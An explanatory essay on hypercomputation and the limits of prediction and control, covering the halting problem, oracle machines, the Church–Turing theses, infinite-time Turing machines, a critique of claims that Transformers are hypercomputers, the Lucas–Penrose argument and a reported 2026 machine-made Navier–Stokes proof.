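# Hypercomputation, unconventional hardware and the limits of what an AI system can predict or control

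## What limits prediction and control

A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that computes something no Turing machine can. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows a finite set of rules one step at a time and has unlimited memory. Given enough time, it can do anything an ordinary digital computer can, so a faster chip is not a hypercomputer. According to *The Church-Turing Thesis* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019), Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot introduced the word in 1999. Logicians had reasoned about such machines since Alan Turing's work of the late 1930s.

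How much of the future a powerful enough computer could predict or control depends on what the obstacles are. A hypercomputer would change a great deal if next month's weather, or the behaviour of someone else's software, is hard to forecast because the answer is uncomputable, but it might change very little if the obstacle is a shortage of time or measurements.

To predict something is to state a future outcome, within some tolerance, before it happens, so a simulation that finishes after the event doesn't count as a prediction. To control something is to choose actions that bring the outcome into a target set, such as a room temperature between 19 and 21 degrees. Either is possible without the other. Astronomers can predict eclipses but can't change them, and a thermostat can keep a room's temperature steady without forecasting the weather outside. But choosing between actions usually requires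 some idea of where each one leads, so most limits on prediction also limit control.

### The halting problem

The machine Turing described in 1936 has a tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine prints or erases a symbol, moves the tape one square, and may change state, as determined by its current state and the symbol it is reading. Turing modelled it on the clerks, then called "computers", who did arithmetic by rote. He also showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can simulate any other if that machine's instructions are on its tape, which is more or less how a modern computer runs a program.

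A counting argument proves that there are things these machines can't compute. One can number all possible programs (first, second, third and so on), and Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are vastly more real numbers than whole numbers. So most real numbers have no program that prints their digits. This argument doesn't identify a question that somebody might want answered, but the halting problem is one. It is the task of deciding, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops.

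Suppose a program H solves the halting problem. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H always finishes and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". A second program, D, takes the text of a program p and uses H to check what p does when given its own text as input. D then does the reverse, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong and no such program can exist.

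Proofs of this shape are diagonal arguments: they set a would-be predictor against a system that reads the prediction and does the opposite.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, though anyone can tell whether many programs stop by looking at them. If a program does stop, running it is enough to show this, but no Turing machine can recognise all the programs that never stop. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one, runs forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. H would therefore have settled that conjecture, and many others, without any mathematics.

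The halting problem originated with Martin Davis in the early 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), although textbooks usually credit the proof of its undecidability to Turing's 1936 paper. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) gives several examples. Turing's paper proved that some real numbers are uncomputable and that no mechanical method decides which formulas of first-order logic are provable. More importantly, the encyclopedia entry explains that the undecidability proof applies only to Turing machines, correcting Christopher Langton's 1989 claim that Turing had proved nobody can specify a machine that solves the halting problem. The proof leaves open whether another kind of machine could solve it, and the theory of hypercomputers studies that possibility.

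### Machines with an oracle

Logicians use an oracle to study the case where some other kind of machine solves the halting problem. An oracle is an imagined device that answers every question of one fixed kind in a single step. Joel David Hamkins's *Infinite Time Turing Machines* describes it as an extra tape. For a given set A of whole numbers, the nth square of this tape holds a 1 if n belongs to A and a 0 if it doesn't. Whole numbers can encode programs and their inputs, so A might hold the answers to every ordinary halting question.

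A machine with that tape solves the halting problem for Turing machines by looking up the answer. But no such machine can decide which programs with access to A halt. Suppose that H, a program with access to A, could decide this. We can build D as before, using only H and an endless loop, so D is also a program with access to A. H must then answer whether D halts when run on its own text, and its answer is wrong for the same reason as before.

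This holds whatever A contains. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) gives the general theorem that, for every set Z of whole numbers, no program with access to Z computes the halting set of Z. Logicians call the step from a set to its halting problem the Turing jump, and it can be repeated without end. An oracle for ordinary halting is followed by an oracle for the halting problem of machines that have the first oracle, then by one for machines that have the second, and so on. Hamkins proves in *Supertask Computation* that machines that run through infinitely many steps also have halting problems they can't decide.

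The argument requires only that a class of machines has programs that are finite texts, that one program can run another as a part of itself, and that a program can loop. No machine in such a class can solve the halting problem for that class, so a hypercomputer that could predict every Turing machine still could not predict every machine like itself. A class can avoid this limit only if its machines are restricted in some way, such as by a fixed bound on memory.

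### Three theses about Turing machines

Whether these limits constrain real machines depends on how Turing machines relate to whatever else might count as computing. Three different claims about that relationship have nearly the same name, and it is easy to argue for one and end up believing another.

The Church–Turing thesis, which is about algorithms, holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever an "effective method" can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an effective method as one that consists of finitely many exact instructions, gives its result after finitely many steps, can be carried out by a person with paper and pencil, and requires no insight or ingenuity. The evidence for the thesis is strong. In 1936 Turing, Alonzo Church, Stephen Kleene and Emil Post had four definitions of what such methods can calculate that looked quite different, yet all four pick out the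 same functions. Nobody has found a counterexample since. Turing also argued directly that a Turing machine can copy every step a human clerk takes, because the clerk takes in a bounded number of symbols at a glance, has finitely many relevant states of mind and alters one symbol at a time. Logicians still disagree about whether an argument like this could amount to a proof. Turing thought it could not, and wrote that the status of a closely related claim was "something between a theorem and a definition".

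The physical Church–Turing thesis holds that no physical process computes more than a Turing machine can. The agreement of the 1936 definitions of computability is no evidence for this, because they all define what a person can calculate by rote, and a machine might do something else. Robin Gandy, Turing's student, gave an argument in 1980 that does address machines, and *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) explains it. Gandy assumed that only finitely many distinguishable structures fit into a bounded region of space, and that influences travel at a limited speed. The next state of each part of a machine then depends only on a bounded neighbourhood, so a Turing machine can compute the next state of the whole part by part. The argument covers deterministic devices that move in discrete steps, but not analog devices or devices that break either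 assumption.

The physical thesis also has weaker and stronger versions, which Copeland and Shagrir, building on a distinction of Gualtiero Piccinini's, call modest, bold and super-bold. The modest version is that every function a physical computing system computes is Turing-computable. The bold version is that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The super-bold version is that a Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of any system's behavior. A working hypercomputer would refute all three, since the bold and super-bold versions each entail the modest one.

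The difference between the bold and super-bold theses matters a good deal for prediction. Every step a Turing machine takes is computable, but no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will ever stop. Physical systems can have the same limit. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no algorithm can decide, from the local interactions in a quantum material, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. They encoded the halting problem into an infinite family of atomic lattices, a model they admit is highly artificial. Their result doesn't imply that such a material does anything a Turing machine can't simulate.

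If the bold thesis is true and a system's starting state is known well enough, some program can compute where the system will be at noon tomorrow to three decimal places, but there may be no program that can compute whether it will ever do a particular thing. Most forecasts that people care about have a date attached, so uncomputability is a rarer obstacle to prediction than the fame of the halting problem suggests. It can still be an obstacle for questions about safety or stability, which often have no date, such as whether a system will ever fail. Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence that even the super-bold version of the thesis fails in the actual universe, but they still think it premature to call it true.

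The extended Church–Turing thesis holds that any reasonable model of computation can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, meaning that T steps on one machine become at most about T^k steps on the other for some fixed k. Conventional designs fit the thesis. A Turing machine with several tapes can test whether a word of length n is a palindrome in a number of steps proportional to n, while a one-tape machine needs on the order of n^2. In general, a one-tape machine can simulate T steps of a multi-tape machine in at most about T^2 steps. Ladha and colleagues also cite a bound of about T^3 for simulating a random-access machine, the model closest to a real computer, on a multi-tape Turing machine.

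The extended thesis is weakest in its use of the word "reasonable", which nobody has defined without either assuming the thesis or settling a famous open problem. Quantum computers are the strongest challenge to it. Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors whole numbers in polynomial time, and no known conventional algorithm does. If quantum computers work at scale and no fast conventional method for factoring exists, the extended thesis is false. The other two theses would be unaffected, since a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though very slowly.

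### Problems sorted by cost

For an input of size n = 300, an algorithm that runs in n^3 steps, which is polynomial time, needs 27 million of them, and a laptop can do that in an instant. An algorithm that runs in 2^n steps needs about 2 × 10^90. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with input size. A complexity class is a set of problems solvable within a stated amount of time, memory or some other resource, and four classes matter most here.

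| Class | Yes-or-no problems in the class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A Turing machine solves them in polynomial time | Given who will work with whom, can we form at least k pairs? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a Turing machine can check in polynomial time | Can any choice of true and false satisfy this list of logical conditions? |
| BQP | A quantum computer solves them in polynomial time, with a chance of error of at most one third | Does this number have a factor between 1 and k? |
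| PSPACE | A Turing machine solves them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win from this position in Hex, on a board of any size? |

The error limit of one third in BQP is arbitrary, because running the algorithm repeatedly and taking the majority answer can make errors as rare as needed.

Some of the relations between these classes are theorems. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE because a machine can try the candidate proofs one after another, reusing the same memory each time. P also lies inside BQP, and BQP lies inside PSPACE. PSPACE lies inside EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. P is strictly smaller than EXP by the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that a sufficiently larger time limit always makes more problems solvable. The proof adds a time limit to the halting argument by building a program that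 runs any given program on that program's own text for a limited number of steps and then answers the opposite.

At least one class in the chain from P through NP and PSPACE to EXP must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. Nearly everybody in the field believes that P differs from NP, but this remains a conjecture, and even the much weaker statement that P differs from PSPACE has no proof. Whether BQP is larger than P is also open, as is the relation between BQP and NP, although few researchers expect quantum computers to solve every NP problem quickly.

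The diagonal argument can't separate P from NP, because it carries over unchanged to oracle machines. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that P and NP are equal relative to some oracles and different relative to others. A proof that holds unchanged for every oracle would imply the same answer for all of them, so no such proof can settle whether P equals NP.

Membership in a hard class is also limited evidence about how hard a particular forecast is, because these classes measure the worst case. The simplex method for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints), for example, takes exponentially many steps on some contrived inputs but finishes much sooner on those that come up in practice. Conversely, P contains problems that need n^100 steps, which is polynomial but too many to be practical, though Ladha and colleagues observe that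 the problems people study almost never need that many.

### Four kinds of limit

A correct forecast might be unavailable for any of four reasons, and the effect of more computing power differs greatly among them.

No program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. A hypercomputer could, by definition, compute some things that no ordinary program can. But the proof of the halting problem also applies to machines equipped with an oracle, so a hypercomputer could not decide whether every machine of its own kind halts.

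A time limit applies when a suitable program exists but finishes too late to be useful. If the best simulation of tomorrow takes two days, tomorrow is computable, but the simulation can't predict it in time. Faster hardware and better algorithms reduce the time needed, and quantum computers may reduce it greatly for some problems.

An information limit comes from what somebody has measured or observed. Suppose two possible present states of a system look identical to every available instrument, but lead to outcomes that differ by more than twice the tolerance. A predictor receives the same data in both cases, so it issues the same forecast, and no single forecast lies within the tolerance of both outcomes. It must fail in at least one of the two cases. The predictor might be an abacus or might have an oracle for the halting problem; the argument never mentions how it computes. It can still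 give good odds, but to do better than that it needs better measurements. (Chaotic systems make this limit bite hard, because in them tiny differences grow quickly.)

Self-reference also limits prediction. Suppose a man listens to your prediction of which hand he will raise, then raises the other one. His behavior is simple enough for a one-line program to describe. You may be right every time if you keep the prediction secret, but if you announce it you will be wrong, however much you know about him and whatever machine you use.

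The self-reference limit is easy to confuse with the computability limit because the halting proof uses the same trick, but they differ in whether a more powerful machine would help. D defeats H because D contains a copy of H, and a machine from a more powerful class, such as one with a halting oracle, could easily determine what D does. The contrary man reacts to the announced prediction itself, whatever its source, so even a more powerful predictor fails unless it is allowed to withhold its prediction.

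Control is subject to all four limits. Suppose a system is running some program, the target is "the program has stopped", and the only available action does nothing. The target is then reachable exactly when the program halts, so no Turing machine can decide in general whether a target is reachable. In more ordinary cases, the search for a good action may take too long, the controller may not know what state the system is in, or an opponent may read the plan and counter it. Apart from any limits on computing, some available action must also be strong enough to reach the target. Feedback can loosen the information limit, however. A thermostat can work without a forecast of when somebody will open a window, because it corrects the temperature afterwards.

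### A machine with 300 bits

The halting theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no machine ever built has. The halting problem should therefore be considered separately for machines with finite memory.

A machine with n bits of total state, including its working memory, registers and place in the program, has 2^n possible settings. If it follows fixed rules and receives nothing from outside while it runs, its current setting determines everything it does next. If it runs for 2^n steps without halting, it has been in 2^n + 1 settings, counting the one it started in, so at least one setting has occurred twice. From that repeat onward, it goes through the same loop forever. The machine therefore either halts within 2^n steps or never halts.

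Halting is decidable for a deterministic machine with n bits of state, because a machine that runs for 2^n steps must have repeated a state and will loop forever. A test can therefore run the machine, count the steps, and answer "runs forever" if the count reaches 2^n. This doesn't contradict the diagonal argument, because the counter takes up roughly another n bits. A program D built from this test would have more than n bits of state, so the test for n-bit machines isn't guaranteed to be right about D.

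A machine with n = 300 bits of memory can hold about 38 characters of plain text, and testing whether it halts may take some 2 × 10^90 steps. A supercomputer running 10^18 steps a second would need around 6 × 10^64 years, and the universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory is also finite, so whether it halts is decidable in principle, but the number of its possible states has more than 38 billion digits. At that size, the difference between "never stops" and "stops within the bound" is of no use to anyone waiting for an answer, so programmers do well to treat the halting theorem as a guide even though it doesn't strictly apply to their machines.

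For bounded systems, then, the obstacle is time, not undecidability. Even that obstacle is less certain than those figures suggest, since 2^n is only the time brute force takes. Many machines allow a shortcut. If a machine counts down from 2^300 and halts at zero, for example, we can tell that it halts without running it. A test that is fast for every memory-bounded machine exists if and only if P equals PSPACE. Any problem in PSPACE can be solved by a memory-bounded machine, which can be changed to halt when the answer is "yes" and loop when it is "no", so a fast halting test would solve the problem quickly. Conversely, the step-counting test runs in a modest amount of memory, so the halting problem for bounded machines is itself in PSPACE and would have a fast test if P equalled PSPACE. Hardly anyone believes that the two classes are equal, but nobody has proved that they differ.

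## Machines that take infinitely many steps

An ordinary computer can never finish executing a program that runs forever, so it never produces all the evidence that the program doesn't halt. The simplest hypercomputer to imagine is one that completes all of the infinitely many steps.

### A machine that speeds up

An accelerating machine, or Zeno machine, is a Turing machine that takes its first step in half a second, its second in a quarter of a second, its third in an eighth, and so on. The first n steps take 1 − 1/2^n seconds, so the machine takes all its steps within one second. It differs only in speed from an ordinary Turing machine, which could run the same finite program and take each of the same steps more slowly.

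To settle a halting question, we program the machine to write 0 on the first square of its tape and then simulate program p on input x. If the simulation halts, even after a trillion steps, the machine goes back to the first square, changes the 0 to a 1 and stops, all within one second. If p runs forever, the machine never changes the 0. After one second, the square therefore shows whether p halts. The machine could settle Goldbach's conjecture this way by simulating a program that searches for a counterexample and halts if it finds one.

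The rules determine what the machine does at every moment before one second has passed, but not its state at one second, because no last step leads into that moment. The philosopher James Thomson gave the standard illustration in 1954. A lamp is on for half a minute, off for a quarter of a minute, on for an eighth, and so on. Each time the lamp is switched on or off, it is switched back before the minute ends, so its history is compatible with its being either on or off after one minute. In 1965 Charles Chihara objected in a similar way to a machine that prints all the digits of π in a minute. He found the idea of completing the process unintelligible because it has no final step.

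Unlike the lamp, the answer square in the halting test changes at most once, so it seems natural to add the rule that after one second it still holds its last value. This rule doesn't follow from the definition of an accelerating machine. It also doesn't determine the value of a square that keeps changing, or the position of a head that has been moving right the whole time. An accelerating machine therefore solves the halting problem only if we add a rule for what its tape holds after infinitely many steps. Physicists have looked for spacetimes that might allow an infinite run, but mathematicians can choose a rule and study its consequences without knowing whether such spacetimes exist.

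### The infinite-time Turing machine

Jeffrey Kidder defined a machine with such a rule in 1989 and worked out its early theory with Joel David Hamkins while both were graduate students at Berkeley. Hamkins returned to the notes in 1996, and he and Andy Lewis presented the full theory in *Infinite Time Turing Machines*. The model specifies the order of the steps but not how long each one takes.

Numbering the steps that come after infinitely many others requires ordinal numbers, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and eventually ω·3, ω·4 and, after all of these, ω². Ordinals such as ω and ω·2, which have no immediate predecessor, are limit ordinals.

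An infinite-time Turing machine has a finite program and three endless tapes, for input, scratch work and output. Every cell holds a 0 or a 1. To get from any stage α to stage α + 1, the machine takes an ordinary Turing-machine step. At a limit stage, the head returns to the first cell and the machine enters a special limit state, for which the program has instructions as it does for any other state. Each cell gets its value from its own history. A cell that has settled on 0 or on 1 keeps that value, and a cell that has switched back and forth without end becomes 1. If C_α(k) is the value of cell k at stage α, the rule at a limit stage λ is

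C_λ(k) = lim sup C_α(k) as α approaches λ,

which equals 1 exactly when the cell shows a 1 at stages arbitrarily close to λ. The machine then carries on computing from there. If it ever enters its halt state, it stops, and the output tape holds the result.

Under this rule, Thomson's lamp ends up on by stipulation. Hamkins notes in a later article, also called *Infinite Time Turing Machines*, that setting such cells to 0 instead gives an equivalent model.

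The same article uses a story to show how badly intuitions from finite runs can fail at a limit. You own infinitely many numbered dollar bills, and the Devil repeatedly buys your lowest-numbered bill for two bills with higher numbers, faster each time. You gain a dollar at each exchange. But bill n goes to the Devil at the nth exchange and never comes back, so after all the exchanges you own nothing. Similarly, a tape with a 1 in cell n for as long as you hold bill n would have infinitely many 1s at every stage before ω but be blank at stage ω.

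### A halting question at stage ω

An infinite-time machine can decide whether an ordinary program p halts on input x. It simulates p on x, and if the simulation halts, which must happen at some finite stage, it writes 1 as its output and halts. If p doesn't halt, the machine passes through every finite stage and enters the limit state at stage ω, where its instruction is to write 0 and halt. It can't enter the limit state in any other way, so the 0 is correct.

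The lim sup rule lets a machine answer some harder questions just as quickly. One is whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. No single success or failure in a search for such pairs would settle this. But a machine can search through the whole numbers in order and, each time it finds a pair, switch a particular cell to 1 and then back to 0. At stage ω that cell holds a 1 if there are infinitely many pairs and a 0 otherwise.

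Hamkins and Lewis prove that their machines can decide every statement of arithmetic, that is, every statement built from addition, multiplication, the usual logical words, and the phrases "for every whole number" and "there is a whole number". A statement with n alternations of those phrases needs at most n limits, so the machines decide every such statement before stage ω². They can therefore decide more than a Turing machine with an oracle for the ordinary halting problem, or with any oracle reached by a finite number of Turing jumps.

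Machines that take infinitely many steps can also work on infinite inputs, because they have time to read them. Such an input can describe an ordering of the whole numbers, with one bit for each pair to show which comes first. The ordering is a well-order if no sequence of numbers descends in it forever. Uncountably many sequences might descend, so these machines can't check them one at a time, even with infinitely many steps.

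Hamkins and Lewis's machine counts through the ordering instead. It keeps a guess at the least element, and each time it finds a smaller one, it updates the guess and switches a flag cell to 1 and back to 0. If the flag is 1 at the next limit, the guess changed infinitely many times and the ordering isn't a well-order. If the flag is 0, the guess is right, and the machine takes another ω steps to erase that element before searching for the least of those that remain. The ordering is a well-order if the machine eventually erases everything, and isn't if the machine reaches a remainder with no least element.

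Logicians call a set Π¹₁ if its definition puts "for every infinite sequence" in front of an arithmetical condition. Membership in a Π¹₁ set reduces to whether some ordering is a well-order, which the machines can decide, so they decide all of these sets. They also decide the complements, which are the Σ¹₁ sets. Hamkins and Lewis also prove that the machines decide only sets in the class Δ¹₂. Each set in this class has two definitions, one of the form "there is a sequence such that for every sequence..." and one with those phrases in the opposite order.

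The machines can also recognise a sequence, c, that they can't produce. One program determines whether any infinite sequence on its input tape is c, but no program given a blank input outputs c. Hamkins and Lewis call this the Lost Melody Theorem, after a tune that you recognise when somebody sings it but can't recall yourself. An ordinary computer that can recognise a particular whole number can find it by trying each number in turn. That method doesn't work here because there are too many infinite sequences to try in turn.

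### Why their own halting problem stays unsolvable

The diagonal argument showing that machines with oracles have limits also applies to machines that take infinitely many steps, though it is less obvious why the extra time doesn't help them get around it.

On a computer with finite memory, a repeated configuration reveals an endless loop, but an infinite-time machine can escape from a repetition. For example, a program that does nothing until it enters the limit state and then halts has the same configuration at every finite stage, yet it halts at stage ω. Hamkins and Lewis show that every run either halts or enters a permanent loop after countably many steps. A loop is permanent only if the same configuration appears at two limit stages and no cell that holds a 0 at those stages turns to 1 in between.

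A machine can use a time limit to decide whether a program p halts by some known stage α, but not whether p ever halts. It runs p alongside a second program that serves as a clock by halting at stage α, and checks which halts first. To decide whether p ever halts from a blank input, the machine would need a clock that runs longer than every program that halts from a blank input. No such clock exists, because it would itself be one of those programs and would have to run longer than itself. The possible clock times also have gaps, which are ordinals at which no program halts from a blank input, although some programs halt later.

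### P and NP with infinite inputs

Every input to an infinite-time machine counts as having length ω. Schindler's *P ≠ NP for infinite time Turing machines* therefore defines a machine as running in polynomial time if, for some fixed whole number m, it halts on every input before stage ω^m. A set belongs to his version of P if a machine decides it within such a bound. It belongs to his version of NP if its members are exactly the inputs x that have a certificate y, itself an infinite sequence, that a machine can check within such a bound.

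Schindler's proof that these two classes differ is short. If a machine decides a set within some fixed countable number of steps, the set is Borel, which means one can build it from very simple sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements. But some Σ¹₁ sets are not Borel. For x to belong to such a set, there must be a y such that x and y together pass a finite check for every whole number n. Given the right y, a machine can finish all these checks by stage ω, so the set is in NP, but it is not in P because it is not Borel. An infinite-time machine can still decide the set, but no countable ordinal bounds the time it needs on every input.

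This has no bearing on the ordinary P versus NP question, which is still open. Schindler's proof works because there are uncountably many certificates, while a finite problem has only finitely many. A later paper Schindler co-wrote, *P is not equal to NP intersect coNP*, shows that for infinite-time machines P is smaller than even the class of problems where both "yes" and "no" answers have certificates. The finite version of that question is also open.

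### Transformers as infinite-time machines

Weerawarana and Braun (2025) claim in *Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications* that this theory describes existing AI systems. Their main example is the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most current language models. A Transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information between tokens, and then a small network processes each token's list separately.

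Their argument starts from a graph in which each point is a configuration of a machine and each arrow is a step. They overlay the graphs from many runs and weight each arrow by how often the machine takes it. They can write this graph as a table of numbers, and the layers of a neural network are also tables of numbers. They then match the parts of the machine to the parts of the network.

| Transformer | Counterpart in the infinite-time machine, according to Weerawarana and Braun |
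|---|---|
| Choosing the training data and the model's size | Specifying the machine |
| Training | Running the machine "through infinity" and calibrating the stages beyond it |
| A token's list of numbers | One or more points in the graph |
| Attention | A search over the graph |
| The small network after attention | Routing along the graph |
| Successive hidden layers | Graphs for successive stages after ω |

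These rows only change the vocabulary unless something in the Transformer depends on an infinite stage, and the layers don't. A network with 100 layers and lists of 10,000 numbers, reading 10,000 tokens, does roughly 10^15 multiplications on numbers with a fixed number of bits, and then produces its output. An ordinary Turing machine could do the same arithmetic, though slowly. Renaming layers 1, 2 and 3 as stages ω + 1, ω + 2 and ω + 3 would add no power, because those stages follow from one another by ordinary steps. An infinite-time machine has an advantage at stage ω + 3 only because of what the limit rule left on its tape at stage ω.

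That leaves training as the only place where an infinite stage might enter. Training adjusts the network's weights a little at a time, and mathematicians study what would happen if the adjustments went on forever. An actual training run stops after a finite number of them, and the network uses the weights it has at that point. Weerawarana and Braun liken the lim sup rule to the way training averages its adjustments over small batches of data, but each example in a batch affects the average, whereas no finite part of a cell's history affects its lim sup. A cell that has shown a million 0s in a row may have a limit of 0 or of 1, depending on what happens later. So a training run that ends after a million updates can't have determined such a limit.

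Weerawarana and Braun assert that the correspondence is an isomorphism, an exact two-way match that preserves structure, but they don't prove it or write down the map. An exact match would have remarkable consequences, because infinite-time machines can decide the ordinary halting problem and finite computations can't.

Elsewhere they make the weaker claim that neural networks approximate infinite-time machines. An ordinary program can guess that a program p runs forever and change its answer if p later halts. It needs at most one change. The halting problem is therefore limit computable, which means that an ordinary program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell when they have. But a program that has to stop guessing after a fixed number of steps will be wrong about some programs that halt later, so cutting off the infinite run removes the power that made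 the machine a hypercomputer.

The weaknesses that they find in Transformers don't need the infinite theory either. Attention becomes expensive for long texts because it compares every token with every other one, so N tokens require about N² comparisons, and one can count these directly. They also cite a formula for long answers: if each token has a chance ε of being wrong, an answer of L tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − ε)^L. With ε at 1 percent and L at 500, that is less than 1 percent. But the formula assumes that the errors are independent and that the system never notices and corrects one. Whether a given system is like that is an empirical matter, and ordinals don't come into it. (What Transformers can compute, as a class, is a better-posed question, and researchers study it with finite models.)

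### The Universal State Machine

Weerawarana and Braun propose replacing neural networks with a "Universal State Machine", which would store what it learns in a graph that users can query and that grows as data arrives, instead of in a fixed number of weights. They claim that it needs no specialised processors, that it cuts training time from weeks to minutes, and that the resources it needs grow only logarithmically with the amount of data. They credit these gains to three algorithms called Lattice Compilation, Voyager Calibration and Electron Synthesis.

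The paper describes each of the three in a sentence or two and gives no procedure that anyone could implement. It reports no experiment with the system and names no dataset on which the system ran. Its only performance curves are for conventional language models and come from a 2020 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues. A learning system built around a growing graph could still be useful, and anyone with a working version could easily test the speed claims by training it and a Transformer on the same data and comparing the times. But a system that runs on off-the-shelf hardware, as this one supposedly does, takes finitely many steps, so even a very fast version would not be a hypercomputer.

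### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Weerawarana and Braun also claim that human thought is already a form of hypercomputation. They rely on the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematical understanding goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. The philosopher John Lucas had published a similar argument in 1961. Both arguments start from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

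Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check. The halting problem shows why such systems are incomplete. Suppose a system F proves only true statements and, for every program that never halts, proves that it never halts. Then an ordinary computer could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching through F's proofs, since either the program would halt or the search would find a proof that it never does. No ordinary computer can solve the halting problem, so some true statements of this kind have no proof in F. Gödel's method constructs a particular sentence G(F), which amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, F does not prove G(F), so G(F) is true.

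The argument then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that some machine produces exactly the arithmetical statements that a human mathematician can establish. Those statements are the theorems of a formal system, F.
2. F is consistent, because the mathematician's reasoning is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove G(F).
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
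5. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine can't produce, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so no machine matches the mathematician.

The best-known reply is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. To conclude that G(F) is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that about a system complicated enough to capture everything a human can prove. F is in much the same position, because under the usual conditions it can prove the "if... then" statement too and lacks only a proof of its own consistency. Hilary Putnam gave this reply to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

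Paul Benacerraf replied to Lucas in 1967 that the mathematician might be a machine without being able to find out which one. Nobody could then write down G(F), because nobody would know what F is. Gödel thought that the human mind surpasses machines, but he was more careful about what his theorem implied. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) quotes him as writing that if the mind is equivalent to a finite machine, then that machine is "unable to understand completely its own functioning". Penrose answered Benacerraf that all the procedures available to mathematicians should be knowable. But his conclusion, as *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) sets it out, is only that mathematicians don't find mathematical truth by a method they could know to be sound. That conclusion is consistent with the brain following an algorithm too complicated for anyone to verify.

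Turing suggested giving up the assumption that mathematicians are consistent, as *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) recounts. Mathematicians do publish mistakes, and Gödel's theorem puts no limit on a machine that sometimes asserts falsehoods and later withdraws them. A defender can reply that the argument is about what mathematicians accept after correcting their errors. But then the argument concerns an idealised mathematician, and someone has to show that this ideal isn't itself mechanical. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) adds that part of a mathematician's work is choosing which assumptions to reason from. This choice is fallible and follows no precise calculus, and nothing in the theorem prevents a machine from making it equally fallibly.

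In 1994 Penrose added a version meant to avoid the problem of knowing that F is consistent. Suppose that I am F, and let F′ be F together with the assumption "I am F". Since I take my own reasoning to be sound, on that assumption I must also take F′ to be sound, so I conclude that G(F′) is true. But F′ can't prove G(F′), although I have just derived it from the assumption that I am F. The weak point is the step where I apply "everything I can establish is true" to my own reasoning, including the reasoning I am in the middle of. Unrestricted claims of that sort tend to produce paradoxes, like the sentence "this sentence is false", whether or not the reasoner is a machine. Peter Koellner has argued that this flaw in the logic probably can't be repaired, even if we grant that the mathematician is sound.

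I find the reply about knowing consistency the hardest to answer. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), a survey of the debate, reports that most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose unconvincing but disagree about what is wrong with them.

Even if Penrose's argument about mathematical insight succeeded, it would not justify Weerawarana and Braun in extending its conclusion to language and motor control. They do so on the grounds that these are bound up with conscious thought, but people don't have to recognise Gödel sentences to talk or catch a ball. The argument would also undermine their own position, because it applies to infinite-time machines too. These machines can't solve their own halting problem, so any one of them that produces only truths must miss some true statements of the form "this infinite-time program never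 halts". If a human could always see the truth that a machine misses, humans would not be infinite-time machines either.

### A machine-made proof in 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that one of its internal systems had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. The system's proof concludes that it can, and OpenAI published it along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and generated about 130 billion tokens, and another model then took 17 hours to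 write the Lean version. At the time of that report, no one had independently verified the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct.

This doesn't refute Lucas or Penrose. Their argument allows a machine to prove very hard theorems, and implies only that every consistent machine is unable to prove certain truths, such as its own Gödel sentence. A proof in Lean is a proof in a formal system, so a Turing machine that listed every possible Lean proof would eventually reach this one, though far too slowly to be useful.

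The result does count against a looser idea that often accompanies the argument, that research mathematics at the highest level needs some insight computation can't supply. If the proof is right, 88 hours of finite arithmetic was enough to solve this problem. People still chose the problem, and mathematicians had already been closing in on a solution, so the run is better evidence about finding proofs than about deciding what is worth proving or which assumptions to start from. It also doesn't show how human mathematicians work, since quite different processes can arrive at the same theorem.

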